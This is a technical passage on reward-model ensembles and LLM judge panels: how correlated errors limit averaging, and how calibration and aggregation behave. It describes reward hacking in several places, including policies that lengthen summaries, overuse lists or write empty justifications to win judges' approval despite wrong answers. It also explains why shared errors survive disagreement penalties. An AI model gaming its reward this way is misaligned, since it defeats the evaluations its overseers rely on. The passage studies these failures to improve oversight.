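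This ratio is the best detector of unfamiliar responses, but it may reveal little about their quality. In the three-response example from the first section, with λ = 0.1, the ratio is 1.6 for the best response, 0.26 for the worse ordinary one and 4.3 for the rare, bad one. The detector correctly ranks the bad response as the most unfamiliar, but it also ranks the best response as more unfamiliar than the worse ordinary one, because successful optimisation makes good responses more common too.

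### Distance-aware models

Distance-aware methods build distance into the reward model's own uncertainty. A standard way to do this is to replace the linear head with a Gaussian process, which assumes that responses with similar features have similar rewards. In the simplest case, with one training example whose reward the developer has measured, the variance at distance d from it is

1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²) / (1 + s²)

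The prior variance is 1, s² is the measurement noise, and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With s² = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, the variance is 0.09 at the example, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. Far from the data, the model's uncertainty returns to its prior level, so the model does not extrapolate a trend with high confidence.

The result depends on ℓ. With ℓ = 10, the variance at a distance of 3 is only 0.17. The result also depends on the backbone, because the head measures distance between features, not texts.

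The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains the network as well as changing its head. It limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which, together with connections that carry the input past each layer, helps keep different inputs apart. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses a similar constraint but estimates how densely the training data occupy each part of feature space. Both were designed for classifiers. Ordinary pretraining does not impose their constraints on a language model, so adding one of these heads to an existing backbone would not by itself make distances in its feature space meaningful.

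Even a perfect measure of distance from the training data would miss errors on familiar text. If annotators consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, the training data would contain many confident, wrong answers with high rewards. A new answer like these would be close to the data, and an ensemble's members would probably agree on its reward.

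## Why members share errors, and how policies exploit them

Averaging several reward models cancels only the errors that differ between them, so an ensemble helps less when its members' errors are more strongly correlated.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each of K members gives a response its true reward plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance s², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance ρs², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by K and leaves the shared part unchanged:

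variance of the mean's error = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it does not affect their spread:

expected variance among the members' scores = s²(1 − ρ)

With s² = 1, ρ = 0.8 and K = 5, the mean's error has a variance of 0.84, so a typical error is about 0.92. The variance among the scores is only 0.2, so the reported spread is about 0.45. Adding members barely helps, because the typical error stays above 0.89 however many there are.

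| Correlation ρ | Typical error, mean of 5 | Typical error, mean of 100 | Typical spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

As the correlation between members' errors rises, the ensemble's error grows and the spread among its members shrinks. The average of five members with ρ = 0.8 is only as accurate as the average of about 1.2 independent ones.

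*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the error members share cannot be identified from their scores alone. If five members all score a response at 2, its true reward may be 2, or it may be 0 with a shared error of 2. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels, or further assumptions about the errors.

This also makes ρ hard to measure. Researchers often use another reward model in place of the true reward, and its own errors can make the members' errors look more correlated than they are. If the members' errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.2, and the evaluator's errors are independent of theirs with variance 1, the measured correlation is 0.6. If the evaluator instead shares the members' errors, those errors cancel when the scores are compared, and the estimate can be too low.

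Afrin and Shihab judged four reward models from three model families against a fifth from another family. Averaging the four reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would, which corresponds to an error correlation ρ of roughly 0.55. They show that two evaluators with independent errors would remove the distortion, but such evaluators are hard to find. The two they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

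A single ρ is also a simplification. Members may make nearly independent mistakes about one kind of response and identical mistakes about another, and optimisation can shift the policy towards the second kind.

### Where shared errors come from

Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model inherit its features and any biases those features carry. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this by using ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities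 they gave to these words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off without closing. In further runs, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after that much training data.

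If an ensemble's members are all built on Llama, they would probably disagree little about a bias they all inherit. However, single words are a narrow test, and ranking freedom above love is not an error in the way that preferring a wrong answer is.

Inherited biases may persist because fine-tuning changes the network only slightly. Weights that the comparisons do not constrain tend to stay near their starting values, and all members of a fine-tune ensemble share those values except in the final layer.

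The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of separately fine-tuned reward models and still got a working reward model, which suggests the weights had not moved far apart. Zhai and colleagues suspect that LoRA makes members especially similar, because each learns only an update to the same frozen weights. Christian and colleagues also used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma further.

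Training on the same comparisons gives every member the same labelling biases. In the Reddit summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues used, for example, the preferred summary was slightly longer on average, so every member could learn to reward length.

Their results with two evaluators provide some evidence that common training data contributes to shared errors. They judged optimised policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the members, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimisation, so the T5 evaluator probably shared some of the flaws that the policies exploited. But the T5 evaluator also belonged to the same model family as the members, so the test does not isolate the effect of the data.

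Similar architectures and pretraining text can also lead separately developed models to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more.

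Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different developers and had different architectures. An ensemble of the best models from several companies may therefore be less diverse than it appears. However, the study tested language models answering questions, not reward models. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the result, because accurate models would agree on correct answers that the key marked wrong.

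### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models per task and size make it possible to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Each set combined five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters, and there were three tasks:

- **TL;DR:** summarising Reddit posts.
- **Helpfulness:** continuing Anthropic's dialogues between a person and an assistant.
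- **XSum/NLI:** summarising news articles, with a reward for consistency with the article.

On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 reward models performed almost identically. Their average accuracy on TL;DR was 65.8, 69.3 and 71.4 per cent at the three sizes. The standard deviation was at most 0.8 percentage points on TL;DR and at most 1.2 on the other two tasks.

The differences appeared when the team used the reward models to choose responses. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and the other reward models scored its pick. A summary drawn at random scored 0.67 on average.

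| Who scored the chosen summary | Average score | Share of the apparent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward model that chose it | 2.88 | 100% |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 89% |
| Others from different pretraining runs | 2.35 | 76% |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed removed about a ninth of the apparent gain, and changing the pretraining seed as well removed about a quarter. Reward models from the same pretraining run therefore shared errors that models from other runs did not. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that their ensembles were too uniform because the members shared a pretrained model. The gap between the last two rows was at least as large for the 3-billion-parameter models as for the 220-million-parameter ones.

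Two reward models from the same run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for two from different runs. During reinforcement learning on TL;DR, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation was lower between models from different runs.

The team then built ensembles of five reward models and compared them with single reward models in best-of-n sampling, with n = 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. The ensembles used the mean reward. The table gives the share of prompts on which the larger T5 evaluator scored the chosen response higher than one from the starting policy.

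| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

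The pretrain ensemble always came first and the single model last. The pretrain ensemble was also significantly ahead on TL;DR under the PaLM 2 evaluator, which the team used only at the largest size. On Helpfulness, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly under this evaluator, but both beat the single model.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and overoptimisation became visible. Pretraining the ensemble members separately reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from λ = 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the T5 evaluator's score from −0.40 to −1.78 for the single model, from −0.39 to −1.31 for the fine-tune ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for the pretrain ensemble.

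With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the single model and both ensembles scored higher at λ = 0.01 than at 0.1. At the weaker penalty, the pretrain ensemble scored 2.37, the fine-tune ensemble 2.36, and the single model 1.73. PaLM 2's win rates nevertheless fell at high KL. On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble helped only slightly.

### Exploits that several members reward

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for flaws that an ensemble does not remove by examining how policies drifted from the training data during reinforcement learning. They compared a policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble with policies trained on its individual members, all with 770 million parameters.

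| Task | Policy trained on the ensemble | Policies trained on single members | Training comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | About 50% of answers were lists | About 50% for three of the five | About 8% were lists, whether preferred or rejected |
| TL;DR | Summaries doubled in length | Length grew substantially | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers | The same for all five | – |

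By one measure, the TL;DR policy also copied about twice as much text from the original post. The comparisons slightly favoured longer summaries and copying, and optimisation greatly amplified both preferences. On XSum/NLI, the policy avoided factual errors by leaving numbers out of its summaries, which is easier than getting them right.

The rise in lists is harder to explain, because the preferred responses contained no more lists than the rejected ones. The reward models may have associated lists with some other quality, such as thoroughness, or inherited the preference from pretraining. A flaw can survive averaging even if it does not affect every member. Only three of the five members led their policies to use lists this heavily, but the ensemble's policy used them about as often as those three policies did.

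The large style changes in these measurements are not always failures, since a list can be the best answer. The fall in evaluator scores under heavy optimisation is stronger evidence of harm. But the style changes do show that members pretrained with different seeds can still reward the same things. All five members had the same architecture and were trained on the same pretraining corpus and comparisons.

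### Why optimisation finds shared errors

A response can win best-of-n sampling because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the true rewards of 64 responses are normally distributed with variance 1, and five members score them with independent or correlated errors, also normal with variance 1. Choosing the response with the highest mean score gives these averages:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
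| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward of the chosen response | 2.14 | 1.73 |
| Amount by which the mean overestimates it | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| Typical spread among the members | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The overestimate is more than three times as large when the errors are correlated, and about 95 per cent of it comes from the shared error. The spread between members is the same as for a random response, because in this model the differences between members are independent of their mean. Selection therefore increases the shared error without increasing the disagreement.

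The error also grows with the number of responses searched. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate from searching n responses is at most √(2v log n), where v measures the variability of the ensemble mean's error. Averaging lowers v, but only down to the part that comes from errors the members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gains from optimising a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on average, and that averaging reward models can bring them closer. If the members' errors are correlated, however, the distance stops shrinking at s√ρ.

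In the example with 64 responses, more search still raises the true reward, but more slowly than it raises the score. The true reward falls only if the members share errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data, which can happen if they have all learned to reward length.

Penalising disagreement can make shared errors relatively more attractive. Suppose one exploit adds 10 to a single member's score and nothing to the other four, and another adds 2 to all five. Both raise the mean by 2. If the members' scores start equal, the first exploit also creates a standard deviation of 4.5, so the mean minus one standard deviation falls by 2.5. The second creates no disagreement, so the penalised score rises by the full 2. A policy optimised against the penalised reward would therefore avoid the first exploit and adopt the second.

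### The same failure with newer models

Using models from different families does not necessarily prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. Four language models (Qwen3-4B itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo) judged whether each solution was correct, and the reward came from averaging the log probabilities they gave to "Yes".

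Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as it had when Qwen3-4B was the only judge. The policy again produced formulaic reasoning that most of the judges approved even when the answer was wrong. In the single-judge run, solutions contained empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Averaging logarithms lowers the reward sharply when even one judge gives "Yes" a low probability. If three judges give it 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four gave it 0.31. The policy still found solutions that earned high rewards despite having wrong answers. Rentschler and Roberts did not train the judges on human comparisons, so a common preference dataset cannot explain the shared flaw. They suspect that the judges generally tend to agree with whatever a solution claims. The result comes from small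 models on one task, and prompted judges may fail differently from trained reward models.

### Making members less alike

Combining reward models from different families should help most when their errors offset each other. If two models' errors each have variance s² and correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance s²(1 + ρ)/2. Independent errors halve the variance, and a correlation of −0.5 cuts it to a quarter.

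*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that one reward model for image editing favoured bright, complex and vivid images, while another had the opposite bias. An ensemble that averaged the preferences of different reward models fell between these two and gave the best results across the benchmarks. Language reward models trained on similar text and comparisons seem more likely to err in the same direction, so this result may not carry over to them.

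The evidence for mixing families of language reward models is more limited. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models for images and text, added a text-only model built on Qwen3 8B to an ensemble. Average accuracy on text benchmarks rose from 80.7 to 82.7 per cent. The new member differed from the others in backbone and training data, and the test did not involve optimising a policy.

Afrin and Shihab tested how well reward models choose among 32 responses per prompt from a small Qwen model. On a standardised scale, a single DeBERTa reward model overestimated its chosen response by an average of 1.27 relative to a separate evaluator. An ensemble of four reward models from three families (DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral) overestimated its choice by 0.69. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best one available narrowed less, from 1.72 to 1.45. Because the ensemble also used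 more models, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from mixing families.

A later test by the same researchers used mathematics problems, where exact answers measure quality reliably. Averaging five reward models made the chosen answer correct 2.8 percentage points more often than using one, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. The gain was small partly because the test was hard, with only 3 per cent of the generated answers correct.

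Training members on different data could remove errors that come from a particular set of comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) combined reward models trained on data with substantially different distributions of prompts and responses. The methods of combining them performed similarly. By the fourth round, ensembles of 160-million-parameter reward models, the larger of the two sizes tested, had approached the performance of a single reward model trained on all the data. Pooling the data was therefore at least as effective in that test, and it requires only one model to score each response.

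Training on data that targets known exploits may not help much either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a single reward model on comparisons between preferred responses and responses that showed the exploits found in an earlier run. The new model was about as accurate as the original, but the policy still overoptimised it, mostly through different exploits. This suggests that correcting one error shared by an ensemble's members could leave others for the policy to find.

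Another approach is to train the members to differ. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) started eight reward models from Llama-3-8B checkpoints and trained them as a group, so that the share of members preferring each response matched the share of annotators who did. The members became clearly different, and often two to four of them matched annotators' votes better than any single reward model could. Members that share a pretrained model can therefore still differ if the training objective rewards it. But these differences reflect disagreements among annotators, so they would not reveal a bias that all the annotators had.

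Lower correlation does not by itself make an ensemble better, because random errors in individual members can also lower it. In the example with s² = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the shared part of the error has variance 0.8 and the individual part 0.2. If a diversity penalty raises the individual variance to 1 and leaves the shared variance unchanged, ρ falls to 0.44 and the spread between members rises from 0.45 to 1. But the typical error of a five-member mean also rises, from 0.92 to 1. The same caution applies to Zhai and colleagues' diversity term for LoRA ensembles.

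A small amount of outside evidence may help more than adding members to the ensemble. Rentschler and Roberts used Qwen3-4B as the only judge but included the correct answer in its prompt for 10 per cent of the training problems, and accuracy remained stable. With answers for only 1 per cent, accuracy declined slightly. This method requires problems with known answers. For open-ended responses, the nearest equivalent is to collect fresh human judgements of the optimised policy's responses.

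## Repeated sampling from generative reward models and panels of judges

A generative reward model writes its assessment as text, whereas the reward models in earlier sections mostly compute a score directly from a network's features. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, usually writes a critique, and ends with a verdict such as "Yes", "B" or a score out of 10. Developers can train a language model to do this or prompt an existing one, which is then called an LLM judge. Both kinds offer several signals of uncertainty, which measure different things.

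| Signal | What the developer varies | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the verdict token | Nothing | How strongly the judge favours the verdict, given the critique it has just written |
| Spread over repeated samples | The random choice of tokens | How much the verdict depends on which critique the judge happens to write |
| Spread over prompts or answer orders | The instructions, or which answer comes first | Sensitivity to details that should not matter |
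| Stated confidence | Nothing | What the judge writes when asked how sure it is |
| Disagreement between models | The model | Differences that come from training data, architecture and size |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, because either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

### What repeated samples measure

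Repeated samples from one judge all use the same weights, unlike the members of an ensemble. Their spread reflects the judge's decoding distribution, the probabilities from which it draws its text, rather than uncertainty left by the training data. If a bias makes the judge choose the longer answer 99 per cent of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 90 per cent of cases, whether or not the longer answer is better.

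The spread also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, so it can change while the judge's epistemic uncertainty stays the same. If the verdict is a single token, a judge that picks answer A 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 picks it 84 per cent of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.

Token probabilities can sometimes show uncertainty that repeated sampling misses. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time while assigning fairly low probability to that answer's tokens. But a strong bias can make the token probabilities high as well as making the samples agree.

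Answer order is a common source of consistent bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3 per cent of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4 per cent and Llama 3 8B on 76.2 per cent. A judge choosing at random would be inconsistent on 50 per cent, so noise alone does not explain the Llama result. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers responses containing advertising, inconsistency averaged 31.4 per cent across eight judges and was 24.4 per cent for the most stable one.

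*BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons on which Claude Haiku 4.5's preference depended on the order of the answers. Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. Sampling many verdicts in one order would make this judge look certain, but swapping the answers once would reveal that its preference depends on order. *Tampered ML* (2026) found that order often changed a judge's stated confidence even on comparisons that the judge got right in both orders.

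Stated confidence is a poor indicator of correctness in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence over 90 per cent of the time under simple prompting, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. This evidence comes from models answering questions, not judging responses.

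### Voting over critiques

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained Gemma models to check solutions to mathematics problems. The verifier writes a critique c and then answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over K sampled critiques:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σ P("Yes" | x, y, c_k)

If the probability of "Yes" is 0.01 after a critique that identifies a mistake and 0.99 after another that misses it, the average is 0.5, even though either critique alone would suggest near certainty. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal uncertainty that isn't visible in the token probability after a single critique.

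A 9-billion-parameter verifier, using 32 critiques per solution, raised the share of school mathematics problems solved by Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73 to 93.4 per cent. This gain came from choosing among several solutions and using critiques, as well as from voting. Voting alone helped even with two critiques, since averaging two sampled critiques beat a single critique written by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

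In a larger test of voting, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write its own principles for judging a prompt, critique the responses against them, and score each response from 1 to 10. Each response's final reward is the sum of its scores over all samples. The table gives average accuracy across four reward-model benchmarks for judges that all use Gemma 2 27B as their base model.

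| Judge | Greedy decoding | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained generative reward model | 69.9% | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| The same, with filtered votes | – | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| Standard LLM judge | 67.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% | – |

Voting over 32 samples was 3.1 points more accurate than using one random sample, but only 1.1 points more accurate than greedy decoding. About two-thirds of the gain over one sample therefore just recovered accuracy lost to random sampling. For the standard judge, voting over eight samples scored below greedy decoding. Some of the improvement may also come from breaking ties, because one sample can give a response only ten different scores, while the sum of 32 can take 289 values.

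The filter is a second reward model, trained on critiques that led to right and wrong verdicts. It discards the half of the votes it rates lowest. Filtering added 1.8 points to the 32-vote result, more than voting had added to greedy decoding. Unlike extra samples, the filter adds information from labels.

Both studies show that averaging critiques can improve a reward, but that doesn't establish that the spread of the votes identifies wrong verdicts. The spread would also be hard to interpret in DeepSeek's version because the team shuffled the responses before each sample, so a split vote could come from the critiques or from the order of the responses.

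### Using the whole judgement distribution

A judge that scores responses from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every score, and greedy decoding keeps only the most likely one. Suppose response A gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, while response B gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. Both score 7 under greedy decoding, but their mean scores are 7.4 and 6.2.

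*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its mode, across four judges and several ways of asking for a verdict. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored responses separately and without a critique, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

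Most of the improvement came from ties. The top scores were equal on 17 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 35 per cent for Llama. In these ties, the mean picked the better response about 70 per cent of the time. When there was no tie, the two rules were about equally accurate.

Asking the judge for a critique first narrowed the distribution. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to 0–1, was 0.103 without a critique and 0.039 with one. Accuracy often fell too. When the mean was used, judges that gave scores were more accurate without a critique in 30 of 40 cases. Wang and colleagues explain that writing a critique commits the judge to one line of reasoning and removes its initial uncertainty. They generated each critique by greedy decoding, so they did not test whether averaging over many critiques would restore the spread.

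The full distribution also helps with order effects. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the two verdicts cancel out. The average probability is 0.65, so averaging still picks A. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote critiques and could declare ties, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 per cent.

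Taking more samples does not necessarily improve calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) measured confidence by the consistency of repeated verdicts. For most models, the expected calibration error was lowest at ten runs, and the models tended to become overconfident as the number of runs grew. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how often the judge votes for an answer, but they don't bring that rate closer to how often the answer is right. If a judge votes for one answer 95 per cent of the time on comparisons where that answer is right 80 per cent of the time, more runs bring the estimate closer to 95 per cent.

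### Panels of different models

A panel of different models is closer to an ensemble than repeated samples from one model are, because the weights at least vary. An early example, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), combined three relatively small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and compared the panel with GPT-4 at judging whether answers to factual questions matched a reference. The table gives Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with human annotators beyond chance.

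| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at a seventh to an eighth of the price. But most of its members also beat GPT-4 on their own. The panel was at most 0.014 better than its best member, and on HotpotQA, Haiku alone beat the panel. GPT-4's result also depended on its prompt, with κ on Natural Questions ranging from 0.518 to 0.725. The best prompt included an instruction not to overthink.

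The evidence for a panel was stronger on open-ended chat, where its ranking of models correlated at 0.917 with the public Chatbot Arena ranking, compared with 0.883 for the best single judge and 0.817 for GPT-4. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R and supplied the human annotators for the factual questions, so an independent replication would be useful.

### When judges make the same mistakes

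Like an ensemble, a panel helps less when its members share errors. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). If they always err together, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. In the middle row below, the judges are all right or all wrong together on a random half of the items and independent on the rest, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5.

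| Errors | Majority right | Panel unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 84.8% | 76% | 86.3% |
| Identical | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The last column matters most for uncertainty. Correlated errors make unanimous verdicts more common and less reliable.

Raw agreement is a misleading measure of similarity, because accurate judges agree whenever they are both right. Two judges that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions even if their errors were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure that adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. The paper found that more capable models make more similar mistakes,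 and that models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.

Kim and colleagues, whose multiple-choice results appeared in the previous section, found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. This was an extreme case, but the companies had announced no connection between them. The study also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what a judge does. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Mistakes or quirks in the human ratings would raise this figure.

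Shared errors also distort rankings. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers were marked wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong.

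Two later studies estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth, using the variance of its average vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 51 may have incorrect reference labels, but in about half of the confusions the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which looks like a shared bias.

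In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the judges' shared errors.

The nominal size of a panel can also be misleading because several judges may share the same underlying model. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) notes that the 44 evaluators with results in LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, are combinations of a few underlying models with different prompts.

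### Weighting judges by reliability

A majority vote gives a weak judge as much influence as a strong one. If three judges make independent errors and have accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 per cent, the majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. If the accuracies are known and don't depend on which answer is correct, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p/(1−p)). In this example the weights are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the strong judge outvotes the other two combined.

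The accuracies usually have to come from somewhere other than human labels, which are scarce. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. A simplified version for yes-or-no verdicts shows how this is possible. Let a_ij be the rate at which judges i and j agree. If their errors are independent,

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

In the example, the strong judge agrees with each weak judge 58 per cent of the time, and the weak judges agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. The left-hand sides of the three equations are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Solving them gives 2p − 1 = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8 for the strong judge. Its accuracy is therefore 90 per cent, which matches the example.

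This calculation fails when judges share errors. If the two weak judges are copies of one model, they always agree, and the third left-hand side becomes 1. The solution then gives the copies an accuracy of 100 per cent and the strong judge 58 per cent, which wrongly ranks the weak judges above the strong one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) therefore models the dependence between judges explicitly. It attributes this dependence to overlapping pretraining data, shared architectures and reused prompt templates.

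Newer methods make better use of limited data. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses the judges' probabilities instead of their final choices and learns a reliability parameter for each judge without human labels. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) places all the items on one quality scale and estimates how sensitive each judge's ratings are to differences in quality. It matched or beat Dawid-Skene on large evaluation sets, and its advantage grew as the sets shrank towards a few hundred items. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts each judge's reliability on each item, selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability, and weights their scores in proportion to it.

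A larger panel can add information, but *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that every extra judge uses up some of the labels available for calibrating and validating the panel.

### Abstaining when the panel splits

A developer can send doubtful comparisons to a person or a stronger judge instead of forcing a verdict. The simplest measure of doubt is vote entropy, the entropy of the share of judges choosing each answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it as a risk score for individual verdicts, along with a version based on Dawid-Skene probabilities. Vote entropy is coarse, because a panel of three is either unanimous or split two to one. Accounting for each judge's reliability distinguishes between different two-to-one splits. If the judges' accuracies are 90, 60 and 60 per cent, and both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand,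 the strong judge's verdict is right 90 per cent of the time when one weak judge dissents and 80 per cent when both do.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a rule that accepts a database query written by a language model only if every judge approves it. If three judges each wrongly approve 20 per cent of faulty queries, the panel accepts 0.8 per cent of them when the judges' errors are independent, but 20 per cent when the judges all wrongly approve the same ones.

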